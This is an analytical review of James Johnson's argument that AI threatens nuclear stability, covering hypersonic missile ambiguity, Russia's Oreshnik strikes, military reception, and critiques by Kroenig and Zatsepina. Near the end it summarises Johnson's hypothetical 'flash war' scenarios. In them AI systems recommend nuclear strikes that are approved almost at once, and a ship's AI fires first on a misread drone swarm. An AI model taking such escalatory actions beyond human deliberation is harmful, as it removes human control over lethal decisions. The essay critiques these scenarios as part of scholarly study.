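Johnson's other case is the hypersonic boost-glide weapon. A rocket lifts it as it would a ballistic missile, but the warhead then glides through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course. Johnson imagines China's early-warning system detecting such a weapon leaving the United States, and he describes three things that Beijing wouldn't know.

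Beijing wouldn't know at first whether the missile was heading for China, which Johnson calls destination ambiguity. A ballistic missile follows a largely predictable path once its engines stop, but a hypersonic glider can change direction. Even if China was the destination, Beijing wouldn't know what the missile would hit (target ambiguity). It might be an air-defence radar, a nuclear command post, or a site that served both purposes. Nor would Beijing know whether the warhead was nuclear or conventional (warhead ambiguity), and tracking the missile wouldn't reveal this, though it would gradually show where the missile was going.

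Johnson thinks better early warning, perhaps with AI, might make China feel more secure about its nuclear forces. It would also let China see an incoming missile sooner, while the target and warhead were still unclear. Better sensors prolong an uncertainty that already exists, because leaders spend more time knowing about the missile without knowing what it is. This is dangerous if they plan to launch on warning, since they have to decide during that time, but it does no harm if they are willing to wait for the impact.

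Johnson expects a state in this position to "assume the worst", which seems too pessimistic for a single missile. One missile can't disarm China, and Acton's calculations suggest that gliders would be less effective than existing non-nuclear weapons at destroying silos. A large salvo aimed at command systems would be much more frightening.

### Are hypersonic missiles faster?

Johnson also argues that hypersonic weapons could greatly speed up a conflict and leave less time for decisions. In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (2021), Tracy and Wright tested whether these weapons arrive sooner than ballistic ones. They simulated a glider like the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle, and a ballistic warhead of the same mass on the same rocket. The ballistic warhead flew either the usual high arc, which uses the least energy, or a flatter path called a depressed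 trajectory.

Over intercontinental distances, the glider was somewhat faster than the warhead on the high arc but slower than the one on the depressed trajectory. The glider takes a shorter path than the high arc, but air resistance slows it throughout its flight. A glider that starts at 6 kilometres a second loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres.

Their figures give a rough flight time of around 27 minutes to a target 8,100 kilometres away. The glide begins 10.1 minutes after launch, with 5,000 kilometres to go, and takes nearly 17 minutes at an average of about 5 kilometres a second. The total is close to the half-hour that a leader facing an ordinary intercontinental missile would have.

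A glider flies low enough that ground radar cannot detect it until it is within a few hundred kilometres. A country with only ground radar that detected a glider 400 kilometres away, moving at 4 kilometres a second, would have less than two minutes' warning. But satellites can detect the heat of the launch and of the glider itself. Tracy and Wright calculate that older American warning satellites could detect a typical glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and that newer ones could follow it almost to the end. China was still developing its own satellite warning when they wrote, so gliders threatened its warning time more in 2020 than they do now.

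In the model, destination ambiguity also shrinks during the flight. By the time the glider had slowed too much for the newer satellites to detect it, it could turn aside by at most about 200 kilometres and fly on for about 400, leaving an area roughly the size of Pennsylvania under threat. China could usually tell by then whether it was the destination, but an area that large could contain both an ordinary air base and a field of nuclear missiles. Johnson's worry about the missile's destination is more convincing early in the glide, when it can still turn towards very different places.

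*In support of US hypersonic system development* (Defense News, 2021) made the fair objection that Tracy and Wright had studied only long-range gliders, which are one part of the American programme. Their result therefore doesn't settle how much time China or Taiwan would have if missiles were launched from nearby. Breaking Defense (2021) also stressed that manoeuvring makes gliders harder to track and shoot down than ballistic missiles. But in a follow-up study, Wright and Tracy found that a glider seems to need speeds well above five times that of sound throughout its glide to evade defences.

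### How much of the danger comes from AI?

Johnson lists six things that AI could add to hypersonic and other long-range missiles:

- navigation and guidance that rely on machine vision
- surveillance that tracks targets, especially mobile ones
- better sensors and systems for releasing missiles
- software that finds patterns in large sets of intelligence data
- help in choosing targets for missiles that need no further instructions after launch
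- prediction of how a conflict might escalate

He adds that Chinese researchers hope to use neural networks to control gliders under extreme heat and rapidly changing conditions.

Tracking mobile targets matters most for stability, because it could threaten a state's ability to retaliate. But drones face the same problem, and a ballistic missile could also use the tracking information. Better guidance would make a glider more useful in war without making its warhead more ambiguous. Johnson notes that long-range ballistic missiles already fly without human control after launch, and that such missiles generally don't require autonomy.

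All three ambiguities would exist without AI, and the Chinese leader in Johnson's example would face almost the same problem. Destination ambiguity comes from the glider's ability to turn, target ambiguity mostly from the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, and warhead ambiguity from missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. The hypersonic case is therefore better evidence for Johnson's worry about entanglement than for his claim about AI.

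### Oreshnik and warhead ambiguity

Russia's use of the Oreshnik missile has since provided a limited test of warhead ambiguity. The missile can carry nuclear warheads, but Russia has fired it at Ukraine with conventional payloads. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia carries out massive attack on Kyiv region, including Oreshnik missile strike* (2026) lists strikes on Dnipro on 21 November 2024, the Lviv region on 9 January 2026 and Bila Tserkva, near Kyiv, in May 2026. Mukhina's *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* (2026) still put the total at three on 11 September 2026. The strikes provide little evidence about destination ambiguity because the Oreshnik is a ballistic missile, although Putin called it hypersonic.

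Russia notified the United States before the first launch. The Kremlin said it sent an automatic message 30 minutes beforehand, and an American official confirmed that notice came through nuclear risk reduction channels, according to Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024). The Pentagon also confirmed the notice and said it had not adjusted its nuclear posture, Interfax's *U.S. pre-notified by Russia of Oreshnik missile launch* reports. Ukraine, the country under attack, at first misidentified the missile and accused Russia of firing an intercontinental one, as SpaceWar reported.

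The evidence that Russia warned Washington before the later strikes is weaker. *Russia Pummels Kyiv in Major Missile and Drone Attack* (2026) reports that Russia had warned Washington before its past Oreshnik strikes, which would include the one in January. The day before the May strike, Volodymyr Zelensky warned publicly that Russia was preparing to use the missile, citing American and European intelligence among other sources, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine, U.S. Embassy Warn of Possible Major Russian Airstrike* (2026). IntelliNews' *Russia fires Oreshnik cruise missiles at Kyiv* reports that Russia notified Washington under a 1988 agreement. That is hard to reconcile with the Kremlin's 2024 statement that no agreement required notice for an intermediate-range missile (TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*). The IntelliNews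 report may rest on an analyst's interpretation of the public alerts.

Besides Oreshnik, Kristensen and colleagues list several missiles with both nuclear and conventional roles that Russia has used in Ukraine, including Kalibr, Kinzhal and Iskander. Ukraine's foreign minister counted 23 launches of another, the 9M729, between August and October 2025. None of these launches led to a nuclear response, but Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, and the missiles weren't flying towards a country that had them.

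Russia also seems to have found the ambiguity useful. CSIS interprets the first Oreshnik launch as a nuclear signal to Ukraine and its Western supporters, which worked only because the missile could have carried a nuclear warhead. Johnson treats ambiguity mainly as a source of misunderstanding, but here Russia used it as a threat while warning Washington to limit the danger. In a war between the United States and China, an attacker counting on surprise would be unlikely to give 30 minutes' notice. Even if it did, the notice couldn't prove what the missile was carrying.

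## Who took the argument up, and what did the US military make of it?

The US military does not seem to have responded officially to Johnson's 2020 article, and there is no known published review of it. At least one scholar has built on it directly. Johnson later spoke to American military audiences about AI and nuclear weapons, mostly to present newer work. Air University now has officers studying many of the dangers he described, but there is no clear sign that the ideas came from him.

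### Who reads an Air University journal?

Air University, which educates Air Force officers, published *Strategic Studies Quarterly* for them as well as for officials and academics. The issue that carried Johnson's paper (Volume 14, Issue 1, 2020) had a similar mix of contributors. Two Army officers wrote on rivalry in orbit and on tactical nuclear weapons, and the Air Force book reviewers ranged from a first lieutenant to a brigadier general. M. A. Thomas called for a strategy against adversaries that use AI.

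The editors made Johnson's paper the issue's only feature article, which shows they thought the subject important to their readers. That doesn't mean the Air Force agreed with him. In December 2021 the same journal published an article by Matthew Kroenig that gave almost the opposite advice.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the article's citations in military journals and officers' theses, which would be a better guide to its influence.

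### Johnson's own military audiences

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, listed Johnson as a speaker at its 2021 deterrence symposium. The listing included his biography but no topic. The invitation suggests that the organisers valued his expertise, but it doesn't show that they had adopted his conclusions.

Johnson was also a non-resident fellow at the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point. He wrote at least two articles for it, both based on later journal papers. One article, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, opens with a false news report from 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter with a thinly veiled nuclear threat. Johnson uses the incident to introduce catalytic war, in which a third party provokes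 a war between two nuclear-armed states.

His other article, the Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age*, is closer to the 2020 paper's argument. He warns that a cyberattack on a nuclear state's command systems, even an accidental one during a limited conventional strike, could push that state to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. He says this risk should make defence planners hesitate to use advanced conventional weapons against regional nuclear powers. According to a note at the end, the views are his own and not those of the academy, the Army or the Pentagon.

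In October 2023 Johnson briefed Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a Pentagon programme that brings in outside experts on security problems, about his book *AI and the Bomb*, published that year. According to the summary in NSI's *AI and the Bomb* (2023), he warned that AI could make nuclear forces easier to find, help attackers reach them with cyber weapons, and misread an adversary's signals. He also described possible benefits, including safer weapons and better safeguards against errors. The session's materials included three of his later articles, two as recommended reading and one as briefing material, but not the 2020 article.

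### The same ideas at Air University

Air University publishes lists of research questions from military organisations, with summaries of relevant student work. The questions in its *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability* came from a missile wing and the intelligence staff of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The wing and the intelligence staff asked how adversaries could use new technology to threaten the command's forces, whether AI belongs in nuclear command and control, and whether a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war.

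A 43-page thesis from 2025 by Captain Connor Bergin covers much of the same ground as Johnson's article. According to its summary, Bergin argues that AI-enabled targeting, constant surveillance, hypersonic weapons and cheap drone swarms threaten bombers and missile submarines. He also warns that shared nuclear and conventional command systems shorten decision times and could cause inadvertent escalation. The summary doesn't mention Johnson, though the thesis might still cite him. The overlap is weak evidence of influence because James Acton and others had written about such entanglement before Johnson did.

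Johnson worries mainly that American weapons will make China fear for its arsenal, while Bergin was answering a question about threats to American forces. He recommends deception and defences against drones and hypersonic missiles, which would protect American bombers but wouldn't make Beijing feel any safer. He also recommends a conventional command system separate from the nuclear one, which would do more to address Johnson's concern. If China knew which American systems were purely conventional, it could attack them without seeming to threaten the nuclear force. But American planners would still need to know which Chinese systems to avoid.

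In a 2025 paper on the same list, Major Joseph Boben concludes that AI could help air defences find stealth bombers by picking out their faint radar returns from clutter. He also concludes that stealth will remain useful if the United States strictly manages its aircraft's signatures and develops ways to counter the AI. His topic is a narrower, more technical version of Johnson's question about whether AI can find nuclear forces.

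Another Air University research question, closer to Johnson's own concern, is how new delivery systems and defences affect adversaries' perceptions of first and second strikes, and whether AI could cause "flash wars" that move too fast for human deliberation. Johnson used that phrase in 2022, but Paul Scharre had used it in his 2018 book *Army of None*, which an Air Force lieutenant reviewed in the same issue as Johnson's article. Judging by their titles, the four student papers listed under the question are about quantum technology, coercion and cyber deterrence, so Air University may still have little student work that answers it directly.

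Elsewhere in the Pentagon, the under secretary for research and engineering thinks the department has used too little AI and needs to integrate it rapidly, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), a National Defense University article. They also argue that AI compresses the cycle of sensing, analysis and response, according to a 2026 Small Wars Journal piece with the same title. Johnson called premature adoption the most pressing nuclear risk. The under secretary was talking about the whole department rather than nuclear forces, so he may not disagree with Johnson about those. Still, his push for rapid integration makes it hard to argue that Johnson's warning has changed policy.

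### Does it matter who has the technology?

The most substantial challenge in the journal to Johnson's kind of argument is Kroenig's *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021). Kroenig, a professor at Georgetown University who also works at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, never names Johnson or cites his article. He disputes a wider literature, citing Acton, Caitlin Talmadge and others, but several of his objections also apply to Johnson.

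Kroenig thinks that "use it or lose it" is a false dilemma. A state that fears a disarming attack has many options besides waiting for it or starting a nuclear war, which is the most damaging and riskiest choice. This is a good point, and it applies to the earlier illustration, in which a leader who faced a 0.6 chance of attack could only wait, with an expected loss of 96, or strike first, with an expected loss of 80. Suppose the leader can also disperse the missile launchers, which brings a certain loss of 5 but reduces the loss from an attack from 160 to 110. The expected loss is then 71, which is better than striking. But if the rival takes the dispersal for preparation to attack, and the chance of its striking first rises to 0.7, the expected loss from dispersing becomes 82, and striking looks slightly better again. Extra options make nuclear war less likely, but some of them may frighten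 the rival.

He also argues that clear nuclear superiority may be more stable than parity. When two sides are evenly matched, each can be unsure who would win, so disputes are harder to settle without fighting. He cites research linking even balances of power to conflict. That evidence isn't enough to show that nuclear superiority is safe, since a weaker nuclear power has more reason to fear for its arsenal. The Cuban missile crisis, probably the most dangerous of the Cold War, happened when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union.

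Kroenig mainly objects that scholars treat states as identical "black boxes" and ignore what those states want. In his view, the United States and its allies want to preserve the existing international order, so giving them better weapons would mostly deter war. Russia and China want to change that order, and might use a new advantage to attack a neighbour. If the United States defended that neighbour, the war could become nuclear. Any technology that shifts the local balance in Eastern Europe or Asia could therefore threaten strategic stability, even if it has no direct effect on nuclear forces. He recommends that democracies keep their technological lead and deny military technology to Russia and China.

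The complaint is only partly fair to Johnson, who names countries throughout and bases much of his argument on the difference between the American and Chinese arsenals. But he says very little about why the two would be at war. Kroenig fills this gap, and some history supports him. In the dataset he uses, Moscow initiated 13 of its 17 crises with nuclear-armed opponents during the Cold War. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine two months after his article appeared also fits his view of Russian aims, though there is little sign that new technology prompted it.

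Kroenig finds it extremely difficult to imagine the United States using a new military advantage to attack Russia or China. Johnson's argument doesn't depend on such an attack, because American forces defending Taiwan could still hit a shared radar and alarm Beijing. Kroenig mentions the danger to shared command systems when he summarises the literature, but none of his objections deals with it separately.

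The two arguments are therefore compatible, but they can support opposite policies. Suppose an American technological lead cuts the chance of war over Taiwan from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If it also raises the chance that such a war goes nuclear from 10 per cent to 25 per cent, the overall risk of nuclear war rises from 1 per cent to 1.25 per cent. If the chance of escalation rises only to 15 per cent, the risk falls to 0.75 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Kroenig's advice depends on the second case being closer to the truth, and he doesn't show that it is.

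### Extending the argument to Russia

Luba Zatsepina, who teaches international relations at Liverpool John Moores University, cites Johnson's article in *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026), where she argues that AI is more dangerous when nuclear powers understand deterrence differently. She attributes to Johnson the view that AI's effect on escalation and deterrence depends less on technical capacity than on how others perceive its purpose, citing page 16, the article's first page.

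Her claim is stronger than the "as much" near the start of Johnson's article. It is closer to his conclusion, so she has taken up the version of his claim that is harder to defend.

Zatsepina also shifts the focus from perceptions of what AI can do, which Johnson called its "functionality", to perceptions of its purpose. She infers that what AI is meant to deter or signal depends on its owner's idea of deterrence. This inference is her own, and it lets her apply the argument to Russia. Johnson's account works best for a state with a small, vulnerable arsenal, which Russia doesn't have. Zatsepina's could apply even if both sides were sure they could retaliate, because they might still misread each other's signals.

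She explains that Russian doctrine treats "strategic deterrence" as a continuous activity that combines military and non-military pressure in peace and war, while Western governments usually think of deterrence more narrowly. She worries that AI systems built on these different assumptions will misinterpret the other side's actions. For example, a system trained on biased historical data might treat a rival's restraint or treaty compliance as weakness and recommend a larger arsenal.

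This is plausible but still a hypothesis. Zatsepina bases it on official documents and other scholars' work, and says she makes no empirical claims about how Russia has integrated AI into its nuclear decision-making. Researchers could test part of it by briefing some language models on Russian doctrine and others on Western doctrine, giving them all the same crisis, and comparing their interpretations. She is clearer than Johnson about what strategic stability means, because she explicitly chooses the wider definition, which covers arms racing as well as first use.

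### What Johnson changed

Johnson supplied some of the missing theory himself in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021). He organises the argument around three causes of inadvertent escalation that he takes from Barry Posen: the security dilemma, the confusion of war, and offensive military doctrines. He also separates accidental from inadvertent escalation, which he hadn't done properly in 2020, and looks at India and Pakistan as well as US relations with China and Russia.

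He also says that technology causes war through its political effects, by changing what states believe about the balance of power. This brings him closer to Kroenig, whose article came out two months later. His evidence about perception is also better. He reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI and often cite outdated or inaccurate projections. That supports the idea that beliefs can differ from capabilities, although Chinese leaders may not share the analysts' beliefs.

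The largest addition is disinformation. Johnson's main example is the crisis that followed a terrorist attack in Indian-controlled Kashmir in 2019. In the journal article, he writes that false stories on social media inflamed opinion and encouraged calls for retaliation against Pakistan. In the Modern War Institute version, he goes further and says the resulting anger and rhetoric led to military retaliation. The first claim is easier to believe, because the attack itself gave India a motive to retaliate. He doesn't show in either version that AI played a part, so the example is evidence about social media rather than AI.

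Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, repeats that AI is unlikely to transform strategy by itself, but gives more attention to its benefits. Better intelligence might give commanders more time to decide. Drones that can stay out for long periods without a remote operator might be harder to destroy, which could strengthen a state's ability to retaliate and reduce its fear of a first strike. These concessions are important because they mean AI could reduce the fear on which much of the 2020 argument depends.

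The article also describes a fictional "flash war" in June 2025. A Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese drone vessel at 6.30 in the morning. By 7.50, Chinese leaders, fearing a disarming attack, have approved a conventional strike on American bases that an AI system recommended. Five minutes later an American system recommends a limited nuclear strike, and a nuclear exchange follows.

In the story, the AI advises leaders, whereas in 2020 Johnson was mostly concerned with AI in conventional weapons. The American system is the one that proposes going nuclear, although Johnson had suggested that the weaker side would feel more pressure to do so. The story also relies on American leaders accepting such advice almost at once, which is the kind of behaviour that Horowitz thinks unlikely. Johnson's recommendation that states separate nuclear weapons and their command systems from conventional ones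 wherever possible follows better from his original argument than from the story.

In *AI and the Bomb*, Johnson combined these ideas into what he calls an "AI-security dilemma". According to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), sudden breakthroughs give states a reason to move first, and civilian technology can look like a hidden military threat. States may also come to fear private companies that no government fully controls. This last point differs most from the usual security dilemma, in which governments fear each other.

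The review calls the book the most important on preventing nuclear war in recent years. It contains almost no criticism and doesn't mention the 2020 article, so it is evidence only of enthusiasm for the book among arms control specialists. A Columbia University scholar and a member of the US Army Reserve's 75th Innovation Command also reviewed the book for a political science journal (Lonergan and Lonergan, 2025, *AI and the Bomb*).

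Johnson returned to the flash war in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson 2025), a paper for an international commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up. It came out in April 2025, two months before the fictional war was set to begin, and he moved the war to 2030. The crisis now takes up to 48 hours to turn nuclear instead of less than an hour and a half. The longer timeline is more believable, but it gives leaders much more time to intervene, which weakens the story as an illustration of machine speed.

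In a second scenario, China invades Taiwan, and an American ship's AI mistakes a reconnaissance swarm for an attack and fires first. China's systems then recommend a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before the human operators fully understand the situation. Johnson's remedies include international standards, wider arms control agreements and human oversight of critical decisions. Human oversight might have stopped the ship from firing, but his list no longer includes separating nuclear from conventional systems, which would do more to reduce the entanglement between them that he emphasised in 2020. In his notes, he cites the book and another of his 2020 articles, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, but not *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability*.
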